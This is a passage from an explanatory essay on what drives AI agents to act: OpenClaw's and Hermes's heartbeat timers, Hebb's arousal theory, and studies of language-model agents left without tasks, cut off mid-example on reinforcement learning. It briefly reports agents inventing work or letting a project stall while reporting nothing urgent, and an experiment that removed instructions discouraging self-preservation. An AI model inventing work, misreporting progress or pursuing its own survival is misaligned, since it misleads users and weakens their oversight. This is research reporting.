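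The two versions had different settings and goals, which is a more basic problem with the comparison. The version without motivations worked in the family home and chose among three goals, namely cleaning an area, maintaining itself and replenishing its energy. The version with motivations worked on the island and could also cook, farm and explore. If the extra goals carried high scores, a program could have collected more utility just by having access to them. Running both versions on the island with the same six goals would have been a fairer test. In the journal version, *La VIDA* (2025), Addison generated the numerical values for the island's goals at random and then reused them, which makes the higher total even harder to interpret.

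Unlike GPS, Alfred has values and experience that can explain why it is farming rather than exploring, and changing its profile could change what it does. But these don't explain why Alfred does anything at all. That depends on a trigger. In the workshop version, the program starts looking for another goal when the number of goals it has adopted, or the number it holds in memory, falls below a minimum, which Addison set at two. The low count sets off a procedure that raises it, much as a cold room sets off the heating.

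The robot with the five motivations likewise acts because a number passes a threshold or tops a ranking, and Luck and d'Inverno's agent adopts whichever goals score highest. All three, like GPS, have a top-level process that runs because somebody built it to run. The motivation layer therefore adds little to the loop as an explanation of why the agent acts at all. It does more to explain why the agent chooses a particular goal, but only through weights and scores for which the agent has no further grounds. People seem to be in a similar position when they say that they hate pain and can't say why. Hume thought that such an answer was good enough, and it is hard to see why a machine should have to give a better one. Still, a man's hatred of pain doesn't depend on anyone keeping a record of it, whereas Alfred's attachment to tidiness consists of a role in its profile and a line in a table that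 Addison wrote by hand.

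## An agent woken by a timer

Alfred looks for a new goal when it has few goals left. Many agents today have a simpler trigger, a timer. They rely on a language model, a program that answers text with text and does nothing between messages, so if nobody writes to it, something else has to start it.

OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a language model work as an assistant by giving it access to a person's files, calendar and chat apps. Its developers call the scheduled signal that wakes the agent a heartbeat. *Heartbeat*, a manual page from mid-2026, describes the process in enough detail to follow one heartbeat from start to finish.

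By default, the program sends the model a message every 30 minutes, or every hour if the user logs in through Anthropic. The message has the same form as one from the user. It tells the model to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md, if there is one, and follow it strictly, not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The file is a short checklist that the user writes or asks the agent to write. The user doesn't normally see a HEARTBEAT_OK reply, because the program deletes the code word and discards the rest of the reply if it is 300 characters or shorter.

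### One tick under four conditions

Suppose a user's checklist has two tasks: checking the inbox every 30 minutes and scanning the calendar every two hours. The agent did both at 10:00. At 10:30 the timer wakes it, and what it does next depends on the checklist.

| What the program finds at 10:30 | Does it call the model? | What the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| The inbox task is due and the calendar task isn't | Yes | The inbox task |
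| The list has only the calendar task, next due at 12:00 | No | Nothing |
| The file is empty, or has only headings and comments | No | Nothing |
| There is no file | Yes | The standard message without a checklist |

When the inbox task is due, the model goes through the email and either reports something urgent or replies HEARTBEAT_OK. The program then records the time to work out when the task is next due. If nothing is due or the file is empty, the program doesn't call the model, which saves the user money. A checklist without intervals goes to the model at every tick. For the case where there is no file, the manual says only that "the model decides what to do".

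An empty file and a missing file both give the model no instructions, yet the program treats them in opposite ways. This makes sense if an empty file means that the user wants nothing done, while a missing one leaves open what the user wants. The file that comes with the program, which OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* reproduces, contains only headings and comments, so the model will do nothing when the timer fires until somebody adds an instruction.

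The program therefore checks the file when the clock triggers it, and whether it then acts depends on the file's contents. The clock isn't strictly necessary, because a user can start a heartbeat immediately with a command, and a background job can start one when it finishes.

### What the model has to go on

Even without a checklist, the model has plenty of text to work from. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the program assembles several plain-text files into the model's standing instructions each time the agent wakes, so the agent doesn't choose whether to read them. The heartbeat section of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, a template for one of these files, suggests checking email, the calendar, social media mentions and the weather two to four times a day. The agent should contact its user if an important email has arrived, if an event is less than two hours away, or if it hasn't said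 anything for more than eight hours. It should keep quiet between 11 at night and 8 in the morning unless something is urgent. Without asking, it may tidy its memory files, update documentation and publish its own changes to a project.

A model woken without a checklist may still read the weather forecast because a developer wrote the word "weather" in a template. By default, its context also includes the earlier conversation, which is presumably why the standard message includes a warning against returning to old tasks.

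The warning replaced nearly opposite instructions. An earlier standard message told the model to consider outstanding tasks and check up on its human during the day, and OpenClaw's manual still explains those phrases. A model that followed that message would have searched the inbox and reminders for things to follow up. The developers changed what the agent was supposed to do at every tick without having to change the timer.

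Nous Research, an AI company, makes a similar agent called Hermes. *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* gives the example of a user who wants to know when the automatic tests on a piece of code have finished. Every 15 minutes, if the conversation is idle, Hermes receives the instruction again and checks the tests. When 14 of the 37 have finished, it replies that it has nothing to report yet. The message that wakes Hermes also includes what the company calls a "Don't-invent-work guard", an instruction to answer briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. The company publishes no figures on how often Hermes invented work without the guard, but it probably added the guard because the problem had come up.

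The guard is a line of text, like the checklist. A clock couldn't replace the guard, because a clock fires whether 14 tests have finished or all 37.

Agents can also do too little when they wake. Notes from Zero's *When Agent Loops Stop Moving* describes its writer's agent, which was supposed to build and document a project at each heartbeat, as well as check a forum. After a while it only checked for replies, decided that nothing urgent had happened, and sent HEARTBEAT_OK, and the project stopped improving. This is one user's account, but it is hard to blame the timer, since the agent woke on time throughout. The agent had taken its instructions to mean that it should look for changes, and it found none.

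OpenClaw's developers have since retired the heartbeat as a separate feature. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation now gets an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check". It still runs every 30 minutes by default, skipping the run if the checklist is empty but not if it is missing. The developers also dropped an experiment in which the program picked out follow-ups from conversations without being asked. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, a user who wants a reminder must now create a job and set its schedule and instructions separately.

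### How Hebb came to accept the engine

The separation is much older than these programs. Donald Hebb made his comparison with an engine and a steering gear in an address to fellow psychologists in September 1954. In the printed version, *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, Hebb (1955) explains that he had previously thought the engine unnecessary.

Before about 1930, physiologists believed that a nerve cell does nothing until something outside excites it. Psychologists tended to think that whole animals, too, stay more or less inactive until hunger, pain or sexual excitement sets them going, and that learned habits then determine what they do. Hebb compares such an animal to a car whose steering is separate from its source of power, except that the animal may have several engines. He remarks that once theorists began to list these engines, it was hard to stop before five: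 hunger, thirst, pain, sex and maternal drives.

The list of drives left a lot out. Young chimpanzees raised from birth in a laboratory nursery were terrified of strangers, although no stranger had ever hurt them. One happily greeted two of its attendants but was terrified when it saw one wearing the other's coat. A theorist could always add another drive to cover such cases, but each new drive explained a little less.

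Around 1930, researchers began to find that nerve cells can fire without any outside stimulus. Hebb concluded that a living brain is active by nature and will stay active as long as it gets enough food and oxygen. If so, psychologists did not need to posit a special source of energy for behaviour. They had to explain only its direction, and perhaps why anyone is ever inactive. One of his experiments, in which schoolchildren chose work over play, seemed to support this. He was astonished when a critic called his psychology "motivationless", because he thought every organised process in the brain was already motivated.

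On that view, the woman on the doorstep doesn't need the cold to make her act. She would be doing something anyway, so we only need to explain why she chose gravel.

### Students who did nothing for $20 a day

Three psychologists at McGill University, Bexton, Heron and Scott, ran the experiment that changed Hebb's mind. They paid male college students $20 a day, plus room and board, to do nothing. For 24 hours a day the students saw nothing and heard and touched very little. They were in no pain and could have food whenever they asked for it. The pay was equivalent to more than $7,000 a year, far more than a student could earn in other ways, so they had a strong reason to stay.

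The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours and then grew increasingly unhappy. They wanted stimulation of almost any kind. The experimenters offered some of them a recorded talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol, and a student might ask to hear it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. Others asked repeatedly for an old stock-market report. One student who badly needed money gave up his $20 a day to do hard labour for $7 or $8.

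A psychologist who believed in separate drives could explain most of this by adding a drive to explore, and Hebb thought one was needed anyway. His own theory had a more serious problem. After four or five hours, students reported being unable to follow a connected train of thought. They did worse on problems and intelligence tests, although they showed no serious emotional change. For a day or more after they came out, they had trouble getting themselves to study. If a well-fed brain organises and motivates its own thinking, these students should have been able to keep thinking for as long as they liked.

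The experiment doesn't cleanly separate what drives thought from what directs it, because isolation deprived the students of both stimulation and things to think about. Students who can't read or talk may lose track of what they were thinking about because nothing reminds them of it. That explanation works less well for the day after, when the students had their books back and still couldn't settle down to study.

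Hebb found a candidate for the engine in then-recent work on the brain stem. Signals from the senses reach the cortex, the outer part of the brain, by two routes. One is quick and direct and carries specific information. The other is slower and runs through a tangle of fibres in the brain stem, where the signals get mixed up. The output goes to wide areas of the cortex and carries no specific information, but it keeps the cortex working. An animal with extensive damage to this brain-stem system stays in a coma.

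A sound or a touch therefore both guides behaviour, which Hebb calls its cue function, and helps keep the brain alert, which he calls its arousal function. Without arousal, the cue has no effect. He decided that arousal in this sense was the same as a general drive, "an engine but not a steering gear", and took back his earlier view.

The heartbeat fits this fairly well. If a user writes an urgent task in HEARTBEAT.md but sets the interval to zero, which switches the heartbeat off, the program also leaves the file out of ordinary conversations, so the model never receives the task. The task is then a cue without arousal, while a timer that fires when the file is empty is roughly arousal without a cue.

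### A timer has nothing like hunger's rise

The comparison works less well for the agent with the empty file. The students, like the agent, had almost nothing to act on, and this made them restless enough to ask for a stock-market report. Hebb's explanation is that when arousal is low, people tend to repeat whatever raises it, so mild danger and mild puzzles attract them. When arousal is already high, more of it disrupts what they are doing. He cites a study of fires and floods in which at least three-quarters of people showed clearly impaired judgement, and many made aimless movements.

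Human arousal therefore slightly influences which actions a person chooses. A bored student doesn't know what he wants, but he wants something to happen, so he favours some actions over others. OpenClaw with an empty file has no such preference. After skipping 40 heartbeats in a row, it handles the next one exactly as it handled the first.

Hunger also differs from a timer in that it grows the longer a person goes without food, so someone who has missed five meals is much hungrier than someone who has missed one. A processor's clock, the signal that sets the pace of a computer's basic operations, doesn't depend on what the computer needs. Modern chips do run faster under a heavy load, but the load measures how much computing is waiting, regardless of its purpose. The heartbeat doesn't depend on need either. It ticks every 30 minutes whether a bill is one day overdue or 20. Nous Research also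 prevents missed ticks from building up, so Hermes gets only one heartbeat after being busy or switched off for several intervals.

Hermes can also adjust its own timer. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* explains that if a user sets up a repeated instruction without choosing an interval, the program starts with a wait of one minute. While the agent's replies stay the same, the wait doubles to two, four and eight minutes, up to a limit of 15. When a reply differs from the previous one, the wait drops back to a minute. If Hermes is watching a data transfer, it will check often while the transfer is moving and rarely while it is stuck. The interval depends on how much is happening, not on how badly anybody needs the data. A transfer that has been stuck since Friday may need attention more than one that is running smoothly, but Hermes will check it less often.

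Hermes can also run without the timer. When a user sets an objective with the /goal command, a second model, the judge, checks after each turn whether the objective has been met. If it hasn't, Hermes starts another turn immediately, and any timed instruction waits. As in Minsky's difference-engine, the gap between the current state and the objective triggers further action, although here the judge has to detect the gap. Hermes needs no other trigger until the judge determines that the objective has been met or Hermes reaches its turn limit.

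### Whether urgency would add direction

In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri says he thinks machines lack a motivation that varies in strength. He starts with hunger. A mildly hungry person may notice the hunger and do nothing, while a very hungry one puts on a coat and walks several blocks in the cold. We usually suppose that the hunger produces a feeling of being motivated, and that the feeling produces the walk.

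Suri doubts that the feeling itself determines what kind of action an agent chooses or how intensely it pursues it. The worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to food when it is hungry, though it is hard to believe that it feels hunger as a person does. He suggests that in people a deeper process in the brain produces both the feeling and the action. If so, a machine could choose a suitable kind of action and pursue it with suitable intensity without feeling anything.

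The worm is better evidence for the conclusion about machines than for the one about people. It shows that an animal can adjust its efforts to its needs without a rich inner life. Human feelings might still affect what people do, even if simpler animals can manage without them. But someone building robots needs only the conclusion about machines.

Suri wants motivation to select the kind of action as well as its intensity, so he is asking for more than a better engine. Whether a variable level of urgency could do both jobs is easier to judge with a simple formula. Suppose an agent scores each option as

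score = *u* × *v* − *c*

where *v* is how well the option would meet a need, *u* is how urgent the need is, and *c* is what the option costs in effort or discomfort. The agent takes the option with the highest score, or does nothing if every score is below zero.

A hungry man can eat stale bread from the cupboard (*v* = 2, *c* = 1) or walk through the cold to a restaurant (*v* = 5, *c* = 8). The numbers are invented. When his hunger is 0.3, the bread scores −0.4 and the restaurant −6.5, so he does neither. When his hunger is 1, the bread scores 1 and the restaurant −3, so he eats the bread. When his hunger is 3, the bread scores 5 and the restaurant 7, so he walks to the restaurant.

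The change in *u* first got him off the sofa and then changed where he went, so urgency can affect direction as well as energy. It changed his destination only because the options differed in cost. If the bread and the restaurant cost the same, he would prefer the restaurant at every level of hunger, and *u* would determine only whether he moved at all. In either case, he had to know already that bread and restaurants are relevant to hunger. If every *v* is zero, no amount of urgency will give the agent a reason to prefer one thing to another.

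Urgency can redirect an agent more thoroughly when the agent has several needs. The robot with the five motivations, for example, stopped exploring to recharge when its battery ran down. In *Neural Networks With Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021) trained networks to switch goals in a similar way. They multiplied the reward for each outcome by a number for how much the agent currently wanted it, and the networks learned to pursue different goals as the numbers changed. (A penalty for each second that passes would also make a learner hurry, but it isn't tied to any particular need.) The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, explains the advantage of this approach using the example of an agent that has to eat, drink, play and sleep. An algorithm that learned each of these separately would have to learn about the world four times.

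These networks come closer to what Suri asks for than a heartbeat does. But their direction still depends on researchers having supplied the list of needs and what satisfies each one. A rising number marked "thirst" sends an agent to water only if training or a programmer has connected that number to water.

OpenClaw's template already contains one rule of this kind, which gives the agent a reason to get in touch with its user after eight hours of saying nothing to them. A developer could easily make the rule more like hunger, so that after ten hours the agent would interrupt other work to write, and after two days it would try a second chat app. The length of the silence would then affect both when the agent acted and what it did first. This would work because the rule specifies a message to the user as the remedy for silence. If the rule only labeled eight hours as a long time, the model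 would have to infer what to do.

The agent with no checklist and no such rule would gain much less. Its builders could have the timer wake it more often as the hours pass, going from every 30 minutes to every five. The model would then have to decide what to do six times as often, with nothing more to base the decision on.

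## A language-model agent with no task

An agent that a timer wakes without a checklist can still look through its user's inbox, calendar and old conversations. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave language models none of these. He told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted, and kept them running.

Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, started from ReAct (short for "reasoning and action"), a common design in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling tools until it completes a task. His version keeps the model running by calling it again as soon as it ends a response. Each call includes the whole history of the model's messages and thoughts, and its last response serves as a note to itself. Every run lasted ten of these rounds, which Szeider calls cycles.

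The agents could write, read, list, delete and search entries in a memory that carried over between cycles. They could also send messages to a human operator, who kept his answers short and normally wrote only when an agent wrote first. They could not run code. If an agent's reflections became too similar, the program notified the agent, but that rarely happened within ten cycles.

Szeider ran six models three times each: GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Grok 4 from xAI.

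### An algorithm nobody asked for

In the second o3 run, the agent first gave itself the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". It checked that it was free to choose, picked ant colonies as its topic, and wrote an outline. The outline included ant colony optimisation, a family of algorithms in which simulated ants look for short routes. The ants leave trails of a chemical called a pheromone on good routes, later ants prefer the stronger trails, and all trails slowly evaporate.

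In the third to fifth cycles, while going over how such algorithms fail, the agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It wrote the idea up as detailed pseudocode, in which it divided by

1 + τ^γ

where τ is the amount of negative pheromone and γ controls how strongly it counts. If γ is 2, a route with no negative pheromone keeps all its attraction, and a route with 3 units keeps a tenth of it.

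The agent then analysed a toy case with two routes and worked out when the algorithm would settle and when it would oscillate. It planned a test in a simple grid world and wrote a Python script for it. It couldn't run the script, so in the last cycle it traced the steps by reasoning and found four bugs. One was a possible division by zero, which it had earlier praised its formula for avoiding. The run ended with a plan to fix the bugs, so it is unknown whether the algorithm works. The idea also wasn't new, since James Montgomery and Marcus Randall had proposed an "anti-pheromone" in 2002.

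If a user had asked for this work, the request would explain why the agent did it. Each step set up the next, much as GPS's subgoals followed from the formula it had to reach, but this doesn't explain why the agent had its first objective or why it kept to it.

### Three patterns in 18 runs

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent treated its freedom as a project to manage and produced something, as o3 did with the ants. In four, it ran experiments on itself. In the other seven, it built philosophical theories about its own nature.

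| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5, o3 and Opus each showed a single pattern in all three of their runs. That is a small sample, and Szeider set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they pick each word, to 0.2 or lower. The low temperature may explain some of the consistency, but it can't explain all of it, because Grok ran at a temperature of zero and still showed all three patterns.

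No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or its interrupted existence, or tried to keep running after its session. Asking or complaining would have been easy, since an agent only had to write to the operator. Continuing after the session would have been much harder with only a memory and a message box, so the lack of attempts is weak evidence of what an agent with more access would do.

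### Where the direction came from

Szeider gave the agent no task but did instruct it to explore. The prompt opened with "You are an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and required all activity to come from the agent, which "must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that did nothing for ten cycles would arguably have disobeyed these instructions. The o3 agent's objective repeats the phrase "continuous exploration".

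The operator supplied some direction as well. One Gemini agent asked what it was for, and the operator replied that the purpose was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them". The agent then chose "emergence" as its first topic, and the operator approved its definition. In its last cycles, an Opus agent asked the operator about the rules of the game they were playing. The operator answered that it wasn't an infinite game, "since I'm mortal", and the agent concluded that finite time gives things meaning.

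The models that wrote to the operator most were also the ones that studied themselves. Sonnet sent about eight messages per run, Opus nearly eight and Gemini about five, compared with two for GPT-5 and fewer than one for o3. The conversations may have led the agents to study themselves, or agents already inclined to do so may have sought more conversation, and Szeider's figures fit both explanations.

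On one reading, the prompt and the operator gave the agents a task, which was to explore something, write it down, and carry on. This explains why the agents were busy and why they chose some of their topics, but not why the same prompt led o3 to algorithms and Opus to the Ship of Theseus.

Szeider attributes this to training. A model that has learned from countless user requests to deliver something finished will probably deliver something even when nobody asks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) had already reported a related tendency in conversations between two copies of the model, which began with prompts as open as "You have complete freedom". In at least nine out of ten conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. No human steered them, though the copies could encourage each other.

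The remaining interpretation is that the agents had motives of their own. The Gemini agent seems to report such a motive directly. It predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its memory first and explained that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to do so. Szeider gives a good reason to distrust such reports. After the tenth cycle, he swapped in other models, gave each the history as if it were its own, and asked it to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a mature human's). GPT-5 gave its own histories a 1, while Sonnet gave its own an average of 8.3. Ratings of the same history could range from 1 to 9 depending on the model.

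A better argument for this reading relies on what the agents did. The o3 agent could have dropped the ants in any cycle, but it kept returning to them and correcting its work. The objective in its notes helps explain why, so it was at least part of the agent's motive, together with the loop that kept calling the model. A tendency that came from elsewhere can still be a motive, as a newborn's hunger is. But a habit can produce the same behavior. A model trained on many research papers may write a plan, then a method, then a list of flaws because such papers follow that order, whether or not the work is making progress.

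### Runs that would separate the readings

Every agent got the same prompt, so Szeider's results can't show how much the prompt mattered. One control prompt could leave out exploration and the demand to be proactive, and give the agent a command for ending the run. Another could describe the agent as designed for continuous rest. If o3 still started building a knowledge base, the original wording would be very unlikely to be the cause. In further runs, the operator could answer every message with the same neutral sentence.

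A motive and a habit might both persist when the wording changes. To tell them apart, an experimenter could supply what the agent seems to want, as the neighbour did by opening the front door. For example, just before the o3 agent writes its script, the experimenter could put a finished and tested version into its memory. The agent would use that version if it wanted a working algorithm, but might write its own anyway if it was following the usual course of a research project.

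Another way to test whether the agent's direction comes mostly from its notes or from the model would be to swap the model halfway, as Szeider did for his ratings, and let the new one run for another ten cycles. If Opus inherited the ant project and kept debugging, that would point to the notes, whereas a turn to asking what it is like to be a colony would point to the model.

### An agent that has to set itself a task

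*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent that was instructed to find its own tasks. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model, in a ReAct loop with one extra step. Before doing anything else, it had to write down a task, which could be a user's request, a modified version of that request or, if there was no request, a task it came up with itself. It then solved the task and saved a summary in a file that it could consult in the next run. It could list, read and write files, and the system prompt encouraged it to be curious.

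Over many runs without an assigned task, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising perfect and square numbers. It solved these tasks very well. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in training data, and think the model had probably never learned to come up with tasks. This is fairly good evidence for the habit reading, because there is no other obvious reason for an agent with no user to write a leap-year checker.

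The agent's failures support the same conclusion. It explored its folder only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. It gave up too early on vague requests. It could answer questions about the program that ran it, but didn't connect that program with itself. When people told it to prefer newer tasks, it did so in the next run but then lost the advice because it hadn't saved it.

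Sometimes the agent also failed to record that it had finished a task, and proposed the same one again. A person who wanted a calculator would stop once there was one in the folder, but this agent stopped only if its notes mentioned the calculator, which suggests that getting a calculator wasn't its motive. Asking it to save the task, the action and the outcome together gave the most varied results.

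Nachkov and colleagues report observations rather than measurements, and a larger model might have chosen more interesting tasks. They propose training agents to choose better tasks, such as ones that are neither too hard nor too easy. Their design also ensures that the agent will have a task, because it can't continue without writing one down. Newer models have superseded those used in both 2025 studies.

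### Most models read and did nothing else

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) come closer to providing the missing control runs. They placed ten models in folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. The prompts were much barer than Szeider's: "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task", or "Explore the environment and decide what to do". Each agent had up to 50 turns and could end the run at any time. No file changed unless the agent changed it.

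In 80.3% of these 1,800 runs, the agent wrote no file and kept going until it ran out of turns or time. Agents looked at the records in 96.9% of runs, often reading the same ones repeatedly. One Mistral model was rereading the introductory file on turn 50. Only 18.7% of runs produced a file or a self-chosen task, although the folders contained overdue reviews and visible errors. When the prompt asked for a short summary, 86% of runs produced something.

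The program kept calling these agents, but they had very little direction. That counts against the idea that a language model with free time naturally finds a project. It also suggests that Szeider's longer prompt, memory tools or operator helped his agents find projects.

Both studies used Claude Sonnet 4. With Szeider's prompt, it experimented on itself or philosophised in every run. In the public-service folders, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped, and it produced something in only about a third of runs. These results aren't directly comparable, because the temperature and tools also differed, and Kozachek and Srivastava's count of products would miss most philosophy. Their agents also had nobody to write to. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, and in Szeider's setup such an agent could have asked the operator for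 one.

The model still made a large difference. The share of runs with a product ranged from zero for Google's Gemma to 90% for Apertus, a Swiss model, though most of what Apertus wrote was generic filler. Kozachek and Srivastava compared these results with 1,000 earlier runs in a nearly empty folder, and the models ranked in much the same order there (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 means an identical order).

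They also reworded the open prompts for two small models. Llama produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and the folder, but its files were always filler. Qwen rarely produced anything, but its files generally agreed with the records. For these two models, at least, the wording affected how often they acted more than what they made. Most of the ten models were small or old by 2026 standards, so stronger ones might notice an overdue review and deal with it.

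### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put stronger models in an environment with more to do. They connected coding assistants to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours there without a task. They climbed, built towers, threw cubes through the ring and drew shapes on the ground. One agent lost the ring in the sea and built a stone heart in memory of it. Another drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, first checking its list of earlier figures to avoid repeats.

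Each agent had a file describing it as naturally curious and easily bored, which looks very much like a hidden task. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without that file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is the best evidence so far that this behaviour doesn't depend on a prompt about curiosity.

The agents still had other hints, however. Their memory file had a template with instructions to record techniques, mark unproven ideas as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them. It isn't surprising that an agent with these instructions would run experiments. The list of available actions also hinted at things to try, such as picking things up and throwing them.

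The agents stayed active largely because of outside intervention. They often declared themselves finished, and the program then replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without a fresh session every hour, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Some rested even when prompted. After building a spiral galaxy out of blocks, one agent wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge and answered several of the program's requests with a single full stop.

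One episode fits the own-motive reading better than anything in Szeider's runs. An agent had recorded a "marathon" of 50 juggling cycles. It later noticed that the catches had happened too fast to be real, because it had been grabbing the blocks before they flew. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. If the model had only been producing a story of triumph, it would have had no need to do this, because its notes already recorded the triumph. But stories about honest athletes giving back medals are also common in training data, so the model may have been imitating those.

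Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agents learned things about an island that no model had seen in training. In a later task, which was to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and newcomers 3.5. This shows that the agents learned from their actions, but not why they took them, since a habit of trying things out would produce the same knowledge.

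The agents' behavior also depended on the model. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, took up a much narrower range of activities with the full curiosity file in place, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. In Szeider's experiment, the GPT-5 agents had been the ones that reliably built projects. The newer version, the different surroundings or both changed that, so we can't conclude from either experiment that GPT models in general build projects.

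### Agents with free time in the open

Some agents without an assigned task now run outside such closed settings, which makes it harder to tell what causes their behaviour. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks, using a modified version of OpenClaw. They removed default instructions that cast the agent as an assistant, discouraged self-preservation and kept it quiet unless somebody addressed it. They gave each agent a monthly budget and counted running out of money as death. They report that the agents moved from reacting to others towards starting things themselves. But an agent that must pay to stay alive has a fairly pressing task. Masumori and colleagues also describe the project as a proof of concept rather than a controlled experiment.

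*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that starts choosing its own work when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It selects from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, so its programmers have already decided which work is worth doing.

The AI Village is a longer-running public example. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes how it grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight. Each agent has its own computer, and they talk in a group chat. The organisers, AI Digest, normally set a shared goal but occasionally let the agents choose.

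AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) covers one such week in October 2025, when the agents made generative art, news digests and bots that used material from NASA. In December the organisers asked for something entirely new, and AI Digest (2025) reports that an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 built a live dashboard of the village's activity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries, which may contain mistakes. But "choose a goal and pursue it" is itself an instruction, and an agent that chose nothing would have failed to follow it. When another free week began in February 2026, the organisers asked the agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor", according to AI Digest. They probably asked because agents had done these things before.

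AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes an earlier free week in which Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a newsletter with eight articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to document all the faults in the platform, and the agents spent most of the week on this, though the faults were probably just their own mistakes in using the computer. The agents had found a problem to work on without anyone asking them for a list of bugs.

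## A learner shaped by reward

Szeider traced the habits of his task-free agents to their training. Developers now do much of that training by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to higher rewards. Nobody has to describe a goal to the program, and the reward appears to take the goal's place. Textbooks commonly say that the program's aim is to collect as much reward as possible. If that were literally true, a learner would have a motive that needed neither a target formula nor a checklist.

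### How a reward changes a policy

At any moment the learner is in some state, such as a square on a map, and picks an action, such as a step north. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action the learner receives a reward *r* and moves to a new state. The return *G* is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

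The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 9 to the return when delayed by one step and 8.1 when delayed by two.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of one. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives the standard notation, in which the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training a model to give an answer more often therefore means making that sequence of tokens more probable.

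The policy is usually a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers, written together as θ. The simplest policy-gradient method changes them after an action by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more probable, *G* is the return that followed the action, and α is a small step size. A large return makes the action much more probable, a small one makes it slightly more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. *G* is only a multiplier here. The learner doesn't have to observe it, remember it or have any idea that it exists.

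Suppose a robot at a junction turns left with a probability of 0.8, and a single number θ controls that probability. In the usual set-up, the direction term is 0.2 after a left turn and −0.8 after a right turn. If both turns earn 5, the average change in θ (leaving out α) is

0.8 × 5 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 5 × 0.8 = 0

If the right turn earns 6 instead, the average change is −0.16, so the robot gradually comes to prefer the right.

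The same holds for any number of actions. If every action earns the same return *c*, the expected change is

Σ π(a | s) × c × ∇ log π(a | s) = c × ∇ Σ π(a | s) = c × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities add up to 1 however θ moves. A million points for everything therefore teaches a learner no more than zero points for everything.

That zero is an average, and a single left turn that earns 5 still makes left turns more probable, so a learner can fall into a habit through luck alone. GRPO, a method many developers use for language models, avoids this by generating several answers to the same question and comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers earn the same reward, the policy doesn't change in response.

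*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) uses GRPO in a quiz where a language model either answers a factual question or says "I don't know". The model's reward is 1 if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". With an accurate grader, a model that has a 70% chance of being right gets 0.7 on average by answering, so it should answer. If its chance is 30%, it should say "I don't know". Adding 10 to all three rewards would change neither choice, but raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.9 would mean the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%.

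The differences between rewards give the learner its direction, but a training program has to start it and run it through one question after another, much as Szeider's program kept calling his agents.

### A clock with a way out

Rewarding an agent for each tick of a timer can favour one action over another, provided the agent can affect how many ticks there are. A timer that only wakes the agent every 30 minutes doesn't favour any action.

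Suppose a robot is three steps from an exit. Reaching the exit ends the episode, and no rewards follow. The discount is 0.9, and each step earns −1. Leaving by the shortest route then scores

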